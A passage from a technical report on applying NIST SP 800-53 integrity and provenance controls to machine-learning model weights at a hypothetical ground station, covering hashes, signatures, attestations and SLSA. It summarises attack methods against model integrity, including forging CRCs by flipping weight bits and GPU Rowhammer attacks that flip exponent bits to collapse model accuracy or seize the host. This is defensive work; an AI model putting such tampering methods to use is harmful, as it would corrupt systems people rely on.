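NIST's discussion of SI-7 allows parity checks and cyclic redundancy checks (CRCs) as well as cryptographic hashes. The first two catch accidental damage but not a deliberate attack. A 32-bit CRC is a linear function of a file's bits, so an attacker who has altered some weights can work out which other bits to flip to restore the original CRC. Flipping the lowest bits of a few dozen weights is enough to do this and barely affects the model's output. The base control therefore doesn't guarantee protection against tampering,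 even when an agency lists the weights in part (a).

### Software, information or both

SI-7 never mentions model weights. Their classification matters because some of the enhancements cover only software and firmware.

Weight files can reasonably be called software. The catalogue's glossary defines software as computer programs and associated data that can change during execution. The inference program, which runs the model, cannot find any vehicles without the weights, and replacing them changes what the system does as much as rewriting its code would. DoD's tailoring guide also seems to treat weights as software, since it marks code authentication, SI-7(15), for the model.

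On the other hand, a weight file in a format such as safetensors contains only numbers and their names. The processor executes the inference program, which reads the weights as data. NIST's examples of software are operating systems, middleware and applications, while its glossary's definition of information includes numerical data, which describes weights well. Weights also normally stay fixed while a model runs.

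If the station treated its weights only as information, it could leave them out of SI-7(15) and install them without authenticating them. SI-7(6) would still apply because it also covers information. But treating weights only as software would also leave gaps, because SA-9(7) and SI-10(5) apply to information. SA-9(7) covers checking data held by an outside provider. SI-10(5) restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, so the station could use it to ban pickle files.

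The security plan should therefore classify weights as both software and information. To avoid a dispute over the weights alone, the station can define a single software component, "vehicle-detection application", that consists of the inference program, weights, configuration and labels. An assessor would have little reason to object to classifying that component as software. NIST's unfinished AI overlays may eventually settle how to classify weights.

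This choice also makes other software controls apply. SI-2, for example, requires organizations to install security-relevant updates within a set time of their release. If the contractor retrains the model because a pattern painted on a roof keeps it from detecting vehicles, the new weights may count as such an update. The station would then have to test and install them within that time.

### Enhancements and baselines

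Open Security Architecture's *SI-07 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*, a page on a public reference site, shows which NIST baselines include each enhancement. SI-7 itself starts at the moderate baseline, so the low baseline doesn't require these integrity checks. The table also lists four related controls from other families.

| Control | Requirement | Applies to | NIST baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
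| SI-7 | Detect unauthorized changes and act on them | Software, firmware, information | Moderate, high |
| SI-7(1) | Check at start-up, at chosen events or at set intervals | Software, firmware, information | Moderate, high |
| SI-7(2) | Notify chosen people automatically | Discrepancies found in integrity checks | High |
| SI-7(5) | Respond automatically | Integrity violations | High |
| SI-7(6) | Use cryptography to detect changes | Software, firmware, information | None |
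| SI-7(7) | Bring detected changes into incident response | Changes the organization lists | Moderate, high |
| SI-7(12) | Verify before execution | Software | None |
| SI-7(15) | Authenticate with cryptography before installation | Software, firmware | High |
| CM-14 | Block components without an approved signature | Software, firmware | None |
| SA-10(1) | Have the developer enable integrity verification | Software, firmware | None |
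| SA-10(6) | Have the developer match updates to master copies | Hardware, software, firmware | None |
| SA-9(7) | Check data while an outside system holds it | Information | None |

FedRAMP, the federal program for authorizing cloud services, sorts its requirements into classes. Its *System and Information Integrity (SI)* gives Class C the same SI-7 entries as NIST's moderate baseline and Class D the same entries as the high baseline.

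No baseline includes SI-7(6), even for high-impact systems. The high baseline requires cryptography at installation, through SI-7(15), but afterwards a system could check its weights with a CRC and still meet every SI-7 requirement in that baseline. The station should therefore add SI-7(6) when it tailors its controls. This takes little extra work because its tools already compute SHA-256 hashes. If the station's system is a national security system, the station must also check the control selections in CNSSI 1253, which can differ from NIST's.

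NIST's discussion of SI-7(6) mentions digital signatures and signed hashes. It also mentions protecting the key "used to generate the hash", which presumably means the private key that signs the hash, since ordinary hash functions have no key. An unsigned list of hashes stored beside the weights would technically be a cryptographic mechanism, but an attacker could replace both the weights and the hashes.

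SI-7(1) lets the organization choose when integrity checks run. One option is "at startup", which is ambiguous for a model because a server may run for six months between restarts while the inference program reloads its weights every night. NIST also allows checks at security-relevant events, such as installing software or discovering a new threat. The organization can use that option to require a check each time a program loads the model.

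After a mismatch, SI-7(2) requires a warning to designated staff, and SI-7(7) makes the mismatch part of incident response, so that staff track it, correct it and keep a record. A single altered file may look like a disk fault, but records showing three in a year, each shortly after a visit by the same maintenance team, would suggest tampering.

### The changed wording of SI-7(12)

Copies of SI-7(12) differ on which software organizations must verify before execution. Release 5.1 of the catalogue limits the requirement to "user-installed software". Open Security Architecture's copy and myctrl.tools' *SI-7(12) Integrity Verification* have only "software". FedRAMP's copy is labelled release 5.2.0 and has a modification date of May 2026, but it still contains "user-installed". The broader wording is almost certainly current, because NIST names SI-7(12) as the one existing control whose requirements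 changed in 5.2.0.

The old wording might exclude the ground station's model, because administrators rather than ordinary users install it, through a formal procedure. The new wording lets the station specify any software. The revised discussion also advises organizations to ensure that software and updates come from authorized sources, in keeping with the release's main focus on safer updates and patches (NIST, 2025). To avoid a dispute, the security plan should give the release number and take the text from NIST's online reference tool.

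### Signed components and suppliers' duties

SI-7(15) requires a mechanism to authenticate components before installation. CM-14 is more direct, requiring the system to block installation of a component unless its signature has been verified as made with an approved certificate. Open Security Architecture's *CM-14 Signed Components* gives patches, version updates and device drivers as examples. An organization can list components individually or by type, so it can add model releases. According to UpGuard's *CM-14*, no NIST baseline includes the control, but FedRAMP's *Configuration Management* requires it for Class D.

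CM-14 refers to certificates, which makes some signing methods awkward to use. OMS allows signing with a bare public key, which has no certificate to approve. Sigstore's keyless method does use certificates, but it issues a new one for each signing session, so the agency couldn't approve each one individually. It would have to approve the issuing authority together with the contractor's identity, and explain this in the plan. A certificate from the agency's own certificate authority fits CM-14's wording best.

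FedRAMP accepts hashes or self-signed certificates where proper signatures are unavailable. This would help a cloud provider that hosts openly released weights whose publisher offers only a hash, as long as the provider gets the hash through a trusted channel.

SA-10(1) and SA-10(6) place duties on the developer through the contract. Under SA-10(1), the contractor must give the station a way to verify what it receives. An OMS signature does this if the contractor also supplies the trusted certificate and the verification software. SA-10(6) requires procedures that keep security-relevant updates identical to the developer's master copies. The contractor could, for example, read back each finished delivery disk on a second computer and compare the hashes with those of the master. This would detect files altered by the disk-writing computer, but not changes an attacker made to the master.

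SA-9(7) applies when the agency stores models with an outside provider, such as a commercial cloud. The agency must be able to check its data without first moving it out. Asking the provider for the file's SHA-256 digest proves little, because the provider could have saved the digest and since lost or changed the file. The agency can instead send a fresh random number *r* and ask for the hash H(*r* ‖ file). The number has to come first because, if it came last, the provider could hash the file once, save the intermediate state and finish the calculation later without the file.

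The agency can compute a set of answers before it uploads the model and later compare the provider's answers with them. For a 140 GB model, one core needs 140 seconds per answer, so a year of daily questions takes about 14 hours to prepare. Downloading random samples is a poor substitute because it can easily miss a small edit. If an attacker has changed one of 140 shards, a random sample of 14 has a 10% chance of including it. Even a correct answer to every question does not prove that the provider serves the same file when a program loads the model, so the check at loading is still necessary.

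### Entries for the ground station

For part (a), the station would list the weights, configuration, labels and any custom code, along with the inference program and its libraries. It should also list the verification software, with its trusted certificates and refused digests, because an attacker who replaced that software could make every other check pass. The list should include metadata too, since NIST counts security attributes, such as a classification marking, as information under SI-7.

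The following schedule is one reasonable way to complete the timing blanks.

| When | What the station checks | Controls | Evidence for an assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Signature, signer, version and all file hashes, before and after transfer to the closed network | SI-7(6), SA-10(1) | The signed manifest and both results |
| Installation | The same items, using the only program that can write to the model directory | SI-7(15), CM-14 | Approved certificates, access settings and a record of a refused test model |
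| Each load | All file hashes, just before the inference program reads the files | SI-7(1), SI-7(12) | Check log and the program's start times |
| Every 24 hours | Hashes of the installed release and the spare release | SI-7(1) | Schedule and results, including missed runs |
| After a warning about a key or supplier | Signer and digest of every stored model | SI-7(1), SI-7(7) | Incident record |

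If the vehicle model has 25 million one-byte weights, it fills 25 MB, and one core hashes it in about 0.03 seconds. Checking it at every load would then add almost no delay. For a 140 GB language model on a slow disk, the same check could delay each start by nearly five minutes, and the station might reload that model less often.

The inference program works from a copy in memory, so an altered file on disk has no effect until the next load, when the station checks it anyway. The daily check finds the change sooner, within 24 hours. If an intruder alters a file on a Monday and the program reloads only on Sundays, staff have at least four days to replace the file before the next load. The daily check also shows whether the spare release is still good before anyone needs it.

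For SI-7(2), the alert would go at once to the operator on duty, the system administrator and the station's security officer. The mission owner also needs to know, because losing the model may change the plan for the day. NIST suggests software developers as possible recipients, but the station shouldn't alert the contractor automatically. If an intruder in the contractor's network caused the problem, the alert could warn them. The security officer can telephone the contractor instead.

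Assessors examine documents, interview staff and test the system. One useful examination is to compare the inference program's start log with the check log. If the program started 40 times last month and the check log has 38 entries, two loads bypassed the check. For a live test, the assessor could change one label in a copy of the model, try to load it, and time how long the alert takes to reach each person on the list. Control SI-6 provides a basis for repeating such tests because it requires organizations to verify that chosen security functions work and to report failures.

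### A failed check during a mission

SI-7(5) offers three automatic responses to a violation: shutting the system down, restarting it, or applying other controls the organization has defined. Shutting down is the safe choice for an office system but may be dangerous at the ground station. Suppose operators are using the model to warn a convoy about vehicles ahead when the daily check finds that `labels.txt` no longer matches the manifest. Shutting down would end the warnings, but running an altered model could produce wrong ones.

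In this case, the model in memory is probably still good because the station checked the files when the program last loaded them. The program can keep running while the station blocks further loads and raises the alarm. An automatic restart would be the worst response because it would discard the working copy, and the altered file would then fail the check at loading. But someone who could change the disk may also have been able to interfere with the running program, so keeping it running is only a temporary measure until the station can switch to something better.

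If the check fails at loading, there is no working copy to keep, so the station needs a spare release in storage that the main system can read but not write to. NIST's discussion lists reversing a change as a possible automatic response, and loading the spare has that effect. The catalogue has separate controls for standby capacity (SI-13(5)), refreshing data from trusted sources (SI-14(1)) and fail-safe procedures (SI-17). FedRAMP doesn't include any of them in its classes, so a cloud-hosted system would have to add them.

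An attacker can exploit automatic responses. If the station shuts down on every mismatch, an attacker can trigger a shutdown by changing one byte of a label file. If it restores the previous release instead, an attacker who knows of a flaw in that release can cause a mismatch to bring it back. The station should therefore approve each spare release separately and withdraw approval when somebody finds a serious flaw in it.

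When no good copy remains, operators can go back to inspecting pictures by eye. SI-22, on information diversity, covers this kind of fallback, where an essential function switches to another source when its main one is corrupted or unavailable. Manual inspection only works if enough trained people are on duty, so the station should practise it.

The remaining option is to run the model despite the failed check. Let *p* be the chance that the altered model gives seriously wrong results, *W* the harm those results would cause, and *N* the harm of having no model. Running it makes sense only if *pW* < *N*. Staff can hardly estimate *p* during an incident, because a disk fault may be harmless but an attacker may have made the model fail on the one vehicle that matters. *W* is easier to judge in advance. It is small if analysts look at every picture and use the model only to set the order, and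 large if operators assume nothing is there when the model flags nothing.

The mission owner should settle these choices before the system goes into service, so that the authorizing official can see them in the plan. SI-10(1), which covers manual overrides of input validation, is a good pattern for the override procedure because it limits overrides to authorized people and requires an audit of each one. The station could also set a time limit and mark every report from the model as unverified. SI-2(7), new in release 5.2.0, provides for a root cause analysis after the incident. The analysis should establish whether a fault or a person changed the file.

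### Weights that change in memory

A verified file can still give wrong results if the weights change after loading. The inference program copies them into GPU memory, where they may stay for months. Sentry hashes them as they arrive, but detecting a later change requires another check.

Rowhammer, an attack on ordinary memory chips, can cause such a change. These chips store each bit as a small electric charge and arrange the bits in rows. Reading one row repeatedly in quick succession can disturb the charge in nearby rows enough to flip a bit before the chip next refreshes it. The attacker doesn't need permission to write to the altered data.

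Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to demonstrate the attack on a separate graphics card. They tested three NVIDIA GPUs with error correction turned off, spending 30 hours on each of four memory banks per GPU. The RTX A6000, a workstation card, had eight bit flips, with at least one in every bank tested. The A100 server card and a laptop RTX 3080 had none. On the A6000, a flip required at least 12,300 activations of one row within a refresh period of about 23 milliseconds.

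The experiment assumed that an attacker and a victim take turns on the same GPU. The attacker finds a bit that flips easily, then frees the memory that contains it. A common memory manager immediately gives that memory to the victim's program, which stores model weights there. The attacker still owns the neighbouring rows and hammers them.

Lin and colleagues tried this on five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. A single flip reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02%, and the other four models also fell below 0.5%. These were the worst results from 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, but eight attempts were usually enough. Only two of the four flips they tried did serious damage, while the other two hardly changed accuracy.

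The difference comes from the position of the flipped bit. A 16-bit floating-point number has a sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. For most weights the top exponent bit is 0, and changing it to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, multiplying the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.01 becomes about 655 and dominates any sum the network uses it in. A flip in the fraction changes a weight by at most about half its value, and usually much less.

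The contractor's compressed model should withstand single flips better, since its one-byte integers have no exponent. With a step size of 0.01, the integer 73 represents 0.73. Flipping its top bit changes it to −55, or −0.55, so the weight is wrong but still small. The step size is usually a floating-point number, though, and a flip there could rescale a whole group of weights.

A collapse to almost zero accuracy is easy to notice. The station could run ten test pictures through the model every few minutes and compare the answers with stored ones. A subtler attack, such as one that hides a single type of vehicle, would require flipping bits at particular places, and the attacker has only eight flippable bits to choose from.

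A newer attack has removed that limit on some cards. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) hammer the important rows much harder than the decoy rows that occupy the chip's built-in defence. With error correction off, they found about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in the 2025 experiment. The most vulnerable card, the A5000, had about 378,000. They found no flips on the tested cards that use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), GDDR6X or newer-generation GDDR6, but they expect that others could extend their methods to newer GPUs.

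### Defences and their costs

NVIDIA's main recommendation against these attacks was to use error-correcting memory. On cards like the A6000, it appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data, which takes up 6.25% of the memory. In the 2025 tests it slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. The extra byte lets the hardware correct one flipped bit in each group and detect two. Three flips can look like a different single error, in which case the hardware changes the wrong bit and reports the error as corrected.

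The 2026 attack produced enough flips to defeat this scheme. With error correction on, four banks of an A6000 had 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one that it missed. Each detected error stopped every program on the GPU until a reset, and the attacker could cause roughly one an hour. If a reset takes 18 minutes, the GPU would be down for about five and a half hours a day. This would give an attacker another way to make the ground station's model unavailable during a mission.

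Lin and colleagues also used such errors to take full control of the host computer, after four days of preparation and an attack lasting less than two minutes. An intruder with that control can alter the verification software and its logs, so hash checks on the same machine are no longer reliable. Error correction is still worth its overhead because it repairs accidental flips and slows attacks. Staff can also watch the GPU's count of corrected errors for a sudden rise, but the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors.

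Keeping untrusted users off the GPU addresses the cause, because the attacker has to run a program on the card. A station that uses a dedicated GPU for one trusted application therefore faces a much smaller risk than a contractor who rents time on a shared one. NVIDIA can also divide some GPUs into partitions with separate memory channels, or assign a whole GPU to one protected virtual machine. According to the 2025 paper, both arrangements block its attack on other users' models by keeping different users' data out of the same memory bank. However, a dedicated card sits idle whenever its owner has no work for it.

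Re-hashing the loaded weights detects changes whatever their cause. For a 40 GB model, copying the weights back to main memory at 20 GB per second takes 2 seconds, and eight cores that each hash 1 GB per second need another 5. Even if the model had to stop for all 7 seconds, a check every ten minutes would take up little more than 1% of its running time. An altered model could still run undetected for up to ten minutes. The loading software may rearrange or convert the weights, so their hash in memory may not match the one in the contractor's manifest. The station would have to compute a reference hash right after loading a verified file.

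In hardware attestation, a processor with a built-in private key signs a report on its firmware and security settings, and another computer compares the report with known good values. This can expose a replaced GPU or altered firmware, but it does not show whether a weight has changed since the report unless trusted software measures the weights again and includes the result in a new report. NVIDIA introduced GPU attestation for confidential computing with the H100, so a station with A6000 cards would need new hardware. On a closed network, the station would also need its own verification server and regular deliveries of reference values.

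SP 800-53 has a separate control for memory protection, SI-16, but it addresses unauthorized code execution, and altering a weight does not execute code. The station can cover this gap under SI-7 by adding "the loaded copy of the weights" to its entry in part (a). It should first have a working way to check that copy, because an assessor will ask to see the results.

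## Applying SR-4 to models and their history

SI-7 checks can show that the ground station's files still match an approved release, while SR-4 concerns how that release came about. SR-4 requires organizations to "document, monitor, and maintain valid provenance" for the systems, components and associated data they specify. NIST defines provenance as the chronology of an item's origin, development, ownership, location and changes. The record may also include the people and processes involved.

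SR-4 covers "associated data," so the classification of weights matters less here than under SI-7. The station can fill in the blank with the vehicle-detection application, the research group's base weights, the fine-tuning pictures, and the programs that trained and compressed the model. If it listed only the application, the contractor could supply a record that began on the day of delivery.

A signature on the final weights covers one point in this history and doesn't identify the research group, the pictures or the compression program. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) makes the same objection to single signatures, because data providers, fine-tuning firms and optimization services may all contribute to one model.

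A digest also doesn't show who owned a file or where it was stored. Suppose the contractor kept the weights on a poorly protected server for three weeks. Matching digests from before and after would show that nobody altered the weights, but someone could still have copied them. An adversary with a copy can take their time searching for paint patterns that the model misses, so the station would want to know about those three weeks even though the file is intact.

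The record has to continue after delivery. NIST advises organizations to assign responsibility for it, agree on how it passes from one organization to the next, and watch for unauthorized changes. Signing every entry helps expose such changes and makes it harder for a supplier to deny an entry later.

### The four enhancements

SR-4(1) requires unique identification of the suppliers, processes and people behind critical components. The identification must be good enough to support an investigation after a compromise or a change such as the sale of a supplier. An email address in a signing certificate is a weak identifier because it can pass to someone else. The contractor should keep a dated list that links each signing identity to a named employee or build server, and record the legal name of each picture supplier.

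SR-4(2) requires unique identifiers for tracking components through the supply chain. NIST gives serial numbers and radio tags as examples, and a digest can serve the same purpose for a model. But every processing step produces a new digest, and identical copies share one, so the digest alone can't show that version 7 followed version 6, or which of five delivery disks went missing. NIST allows several identifiers for one component, so the contractor can also give each release a version number and each disk a serial number.

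SR-4(3) requires controls to validate that a component is genuine and unaltered on receipt. NIST lists cryptographic hashes and digital signatures among the technical ways to do this, so verifying an OMS signature at delivery directly fits this enhancement. NIST also mentions performance outside the specification as a possible sign of tampering. If the contractor reports 91% accuracy on a fixed set of test pictures but the station measures 84% on the same set, something is wrong even if the signature is valid. The station's software may scale the pictures differently, or the contractor may have signed the wrong file.

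SR-4(4) covers pedigree, which means validated internal composition and provenance. For software, NIST says internal composition includes the open-source and proprietary code in a product and the version of each component. An analyst can often find known libraries in a finished program by matching pieces of code. Matching can't identify the training data in a weights file, because all the training pictures adjust the same 25 million numbers and no part of the file corresponds to a particular picture or supplier. The analyst can read the names and sizes of the layers from the file, but not what the developer trained them on. Statistical tests can sometimes suggest that a known picture was in the training set, but they can't produce a complete list.

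The station can test one part of the pedigree, the claim that the model descends from the research group's release. For each layer it can compute

*d* = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖

where W is the layer in the base model, W′ is the same layer in the delivered model after conversion from one-byte integers back to approximate values, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Two layers of similar overall size that developers trained separately from random starting values would give a *d* of about √2, or 1.4. Fine-tuning usually moves weights much less than that, so a small *d* supports the claimed descent. It reveals nothing about the fine-tuning pictures.

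For everything else, SR-4(4) depends on documents. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes two inventory formats, CycloneDX ML-BOM and the SPDX AI profiles, that extend software component lists to models and datasets. It also describes a tool, kBs-aibom, that marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved and points to the evidence. With these labels, an assessor of the vehicle model could see that the network's design was inferred from the file but the list of picture sources was only declared.

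### Baselines and component authenticity

NIST's baselines don't include SR-4 or any of its enhancements, even for high-impact systems. CNSS adds SR-4 to every baseline for national security systems, citing advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay inside a network for a long time) and its own directive on supply-chain risk.

| Control | Subject | NIST baselines | National security baselines |
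|---|---|---|---|
| SR-3(3) | Passing controls down to subcontractors | None | All |
| SR-4 | Provenance | None | All |
| SR-4(1) to SR-4(4) | Identity, tracking, validation, pedigree | None | None |
| SR-11 | Component authenticity | All | All |
| SR-11(1) | Anti-counterfeit training | All | All |
| SR-11(2) | Configuration control during service and repair | All | All |
| SR-11(3) | Anti-counterfeit scanning | None | None |

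The ground station follows CNSSI 1253, so it starts with SR-4 whatever its impact level. But CNSS does not fill in the control's blank and leaves out SR-4(3) and SI-7(6), so an agency could try to meet SR-4 with an unsigned spreadsheet of suppliers. The station should add SR-4(2) and SR-4(3), which need little beyond the digests and signatures it already uses. It should add SR-4(4) only if the security plan explains which parts of the pedigree someone can validate.

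SR-11 requires policy and procedures for detecting counterfeit components, keeping them out of the system and reporting them. A counterfeit model might be an altered copy released under the research group's name. A signature check can detect the copy if the station knows who the genuine signer is. Because SR-11 is in every baseline, an agency outside the national security community may find it easier to justify signature checks on models under SR-11 than under SR-4.

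SR-3(3) requires the controls in a prime contract to appear in the subcontracts too. This helps the contractor's customer trace the data further back, because a firm that sells vehicle pictures to the contractor would have to supply provenance records. The requirement doesn't extend to the research group, which published its weights openly and has no contract with anyone in the chain.

### What NIST asks of developers

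*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) gives NIST's advice for developers. It adds AI-specific recommendations to NIST's general framework for secure software development, with a suggested priority for each task.

| Task | Recommendation | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PS.2.1 | Provide hashes or signatures for a model, its components and its documentation, and sign changes to the model | Medium |
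| PS.3.1 | Archive each release with documentation of the entire training process | Low |
| PS.3.2 | Track the provenance of a model, its components and derivatives, including training libraries and pipelines | Medium |
| PW.3.2 | Track the provenance of training and test data, and document which data have no known provenance | Medium |
| PW.4.4 | Verify the integrity, provenance and security of acquired models, datasets and adaptation layers before use | High |
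| PW.6.2 | Consider recording the versions and features of compilers and build tools | Low |

NIST ranks checking an acquired model above providing the hashes and provenance needed for the check. The contractor both acquires and supplies models, so it should give the two tasks equal priority. It should also raise the priority of PW.6.2, because unrecorded compiler settings were one reason Liu and Tsai could not at first repeat the compression of published models.

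Booth and colleagues acknowledge that weights are harder to trace than source code. Developers can manage the code that defines a network with ordinary version control, but the weights exist only after training, and tracking every aspect of data collection, processing and training is difficult. NIST therefore asks organizations to document which parts their secure practices do not cover. This advice is also useful for SR-4, because an authorizing official can weigh a gap that the contractor has disclosed.

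The ground station can't assume that SP 800-218A applies. The document covers generative AI and dual-use foundation models, which have at least tens of billions of parameters, and the vehicle model is neither. NIST also describes the document as a starting point and lets organizations omit items. However, NIST suggests that buyers and producers agree on who performs each task and how they will attest to it, so the station's agency can write the relevant tasks into the contract.

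### A provenance chain for the vehicle model

A plain signature is poorly suited to recording several steps. According to SLSA, it conveys a single piece of information about a file, and the signer and verifier must agree separately on what that is. For example, a signature made with one key might mean "we built this", and a signature made with another might mean "we tested this". An attestation states its meaning in the signed text, so one key can sign many kinds of claims. An attestation can also link to other artifacts by their digests.

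The vehicle model's history needs five attestations. The digests below are invented and shortened, and 7c1e is the root hash of the delivered directory.

| Step | Input digests | Output digest | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | None listed | 3b90 | Research group |
| Fine-tuning data | 91d4 and e07b (two picture collections) | 5a17 | Contractor's data team |
| Training run | 3b90, 5a17 and 2f6c (training code) | c8e2 | Contractor's training platform |
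| Compression | c8e2, 84ab (calibration file) and bb35 (compression program) | 7c1e | Contractor's build server |
| Delivery | 7c1e | 7c1e | Ground station |

To follow the chain, the station hashes the delivered files and gets 7c1e. It finds the compression attestation with that output, checks the build server's signature, and reads the input digest, c8e2. The training attestation has c8e2 as its output and leads back to the pictures and the base weights. The station hashes only the files it received and compares digests for the earlier steps, so the contractor doesn't have to hand over its picture collection.

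This design still lets someone swap one attestation for another about the same digest. A contractor that wanted to hide an embarrassing picture supplier could sign a new attestation for 5a17 that lists different sources. To prevent this, the training attestation can include both the digest of the data and the hash of the original data attestation. An honest correction then needs its own signed entry, and the original stays visible.

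### When a party does not sign

If the research group released its weights without a signature, the contractor can sign a receipt that lists the digest, the web address and the download date. The chain then documents what happened from that day on, but not who made the weights or whether the site was serving the genuine ones. Matching digests from other organizations that downloaded the release earlier would show that they received the same file, which makes it less likely that an attacker targeted the contractor alone.

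An image supplier may refuse to sign because its methods or customers are confidential. The contractor can still hash what it received and record the origin as unknown, as NIST recommends under PW.3.2. It could also give the supplier's name to a government reviewer but leave it out of the attestation.

At the training step, who signs the record matters more than whether it is signed. If the contractor rents computers from a company that doesn't issue attestations, one of the contractor's engineers may sign the record by hand. That engineer could train on extra pictures and leave them out of the list. A platform that writes the record itself makes this harder, but doesn't prove that the run happened exactly as recorded.

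Compression is the only step the station may be able to repeat. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever compresses a model sign a manifest of all the inputs: the source weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the build environment, and accompanying files such as the tokenizer. The calibration file, which is easy to overlook, records which weights matter most when the model runs on sample inputs. Some compression programs use it to round those weights more carefully. Liu and Tsai recomputed one publisher's calibration file from the same text. None of its 186 entries matched exactly, and using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. The contractor therefore has to keep and hash the calibration file itself, because the sample pictures are not enough to recreate it.

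Repeating the compression verifies only that step. If the fine-tuned model already contains a backdoor, compression without tampering preserves it, and the rerun will still produce a matching result.

Without the station's own attestation at delivery, which is easy to skip because the file doesn't change, the signed record ends when the file leaves the contractor. Investigators who later want to know which release was in use on the day of a mistaken report would have to rely on ordinary logs, which an intruder may have edited.

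A missing attestation does not invalidate the later ones. If only the research group's signature is missing, the station can still establish everything the contractor did. The security plan should identify the missing attestation and state how the station compensated, such as by extra testing of the base weights.

### SLSA provenance for a training run

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) has a standard format for describing a software build, and the same format can describe a training run. According to *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, it covers the subject, the builder, the build definition, the parameters and the dependencies. Gan and Ghodsi note that Google has proposed using SLSA together with Sigstore for machine learning. For the contractor's fine-tuning, a simplified version might look like this:

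```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "vehicles-finetuned", "digest": { "sha256": "c8e2…" } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "fine-tuning job",
      "externalParameters": {
        "epochs": 12, "learningRate": 0.0001, "seed": 41
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "name": "base weights", "digest": { "sha256": "3b90…" } },
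        { "name": "vehicle pictures", "digest": { "sha256": "5a17…" } },
        { "name": "training code", "digest": { "sha256": "2f6c…" } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "contractor training platform" }
    }
  }
}
```

SLSA also grades how reliable such a record is. At build level 1, the record only has to exist. At level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs it. At level 3, the platform also isolates runs from one another and prevents the user's build steps from accessing its signing key, so an engineer who controls the training script can't forge the record.

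Even at level 3, SLSA requires only a best effort at listing every dependency. A training script with network access could fetch another thousand pictures that never appear under `resolvedDependencies`. The contractor can prevent most such omissions by running the job without network access and giving it read-only access to only the three listed inputs.

Training runs also last longer than most software builds, and they stop and restart. The training program periodically saves the weights to a checkpoint file and resumes from the latest one after a failure. If someone replaces a checkpoint while the run is paused, the final attestation still lists the original inputs, even though the final weights came partly from the replacement. The platform should therefore hash every checkpoint as it is saved and check the hash before resuming.

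### Verification summaries and re-signed models

To check a full chain itself, the station needs trusted keys for the research group, the contractor's data team, its training platform and its build server, and must keep them current on a closed network. Under SLSA, a trusted organization can instead check the attestations against a policy and sign a short verification summary with the model's digest, the policy, the result and the SLSA level reached.

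Suppose the agency's acquisition office does this for 40 ground stations. Each station then needs only the office's key to confirm that release 7c1e passed. The contractor can also show its picture sources to the office without revealing them to every station, which helps when suppliers are confidential. But an error or break-in at the office affects all 40 stations.

A summary can also go out of date. If the office approves the model in March and learns in June that one picture supplier was hostile, the March summary still has a valid signature. To find out which models used that supplier's pictures, the office needs the original attestations. SLSA makes it optional for a summary to list the attestations that the verifier consulted. The agency should require the list and archive the attestations themselves, so that the office can search for every model whose chain contains the supplier's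 collection, e07b.

Re-signing can destroy this information. If the agency's model registry checks the contractor's signature at upload, signs the model with its own key, and keeps only the model and the new signature, a station can confirm that the registry approved the file but not who trained the model or on what data. The station also has no signed evidence against the contractor if the provenance record proves false. NIST wants provenance records that nobody can later repudiate, and the registry's signature can't stop the contractor from denying that it made the record.

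Security also suffers, because an attacker who steals the registry's key can introduce any model. Stations that also required the contractor's attestation would reject it. If the registry converts the weights to another format, the damage is worse, because copies of the old attestations surviving elsewhere refer to a digest that no longer matches the file.

A registry can avoid this by adding its signature to the existing ones and distributing the whole set. If it converts a model, it should sign an attestation that lists the original model's digest as input and the converted model's digest as output. Buyers should ask for the earlier records whenever the publisher didn't train the model, as with NVIDIA's signed version of Meta's Llama 3.1.

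### Systems that record lineage

People forget to write attestations, so researchers have built systems that produce them automatically. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype from Intel Labs. A small program runs beside each stage of the work, hashes all of that stage's inputs and outputs, and signs a record of what happened. Each record includes the hashes of its inputs' records, which links the stages. The prototype stores the records in a modified version of Sigstore's Rekor log.

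Atlas runs the stages inside trusted execution environments, which are processor features that isolate a program's memory from the rest of the machine and its administrators, and can sign a report on the software inside. The environment also supplies the signing key for each record. A dishonest employee at a cloud company would therefore have trouble altering the training run or forging its record. For the contractor, these records would partly replace an engineer's handwritten account of a run on rented computers.

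The measured overhead is modest. In preliminary tests, Atlas increased training time by less than 8%, mostly because it had to generate records. At that rate, a ten-day run would take up to 19 hours longer. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half. Spoczynski and colleagues also cite a separate system that fine-tuned the Llama 2 language model in trusted execution environments with an overhead below 10%.

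These figures come from fine-tuning BERT, which is a fairly small language model, and from a model that ranks search results. Spoczynski and colleagues give no absolute times and plan fuller benchmarks. They also call supporting GPU attestation a challenge. Most large training runs do nearly all their arithmetic on GPUs, so a record that covers only the main processor misses most of the computation. The design does not address physical attacks on the hardware, and it assumes that whoever runs the log and checks the records is honest.

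More common tools don't go this far. Experiment trackers such as Weights and Biases record settings, datasets and results in detail, but according to Spoczynski and colleagues they typically don't authenticate the records. The records are therefore weak evidence for a customer, though they are convenient for a contractor's own staff. LakeFS applies version control to datasets, but it doesn't let a downstream user verify their provenance.

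Someone also has to act on the records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes gates that hash and scan each incoming model, check its provenance and signatures, and quarantine it if something is missing. The delays these gates cause and the time staff spend on quarantined models have not yet been measured. A slow gate would probably still be acceptable for the ground station, which receives a few models a year.

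### The IETF draft on model attestation

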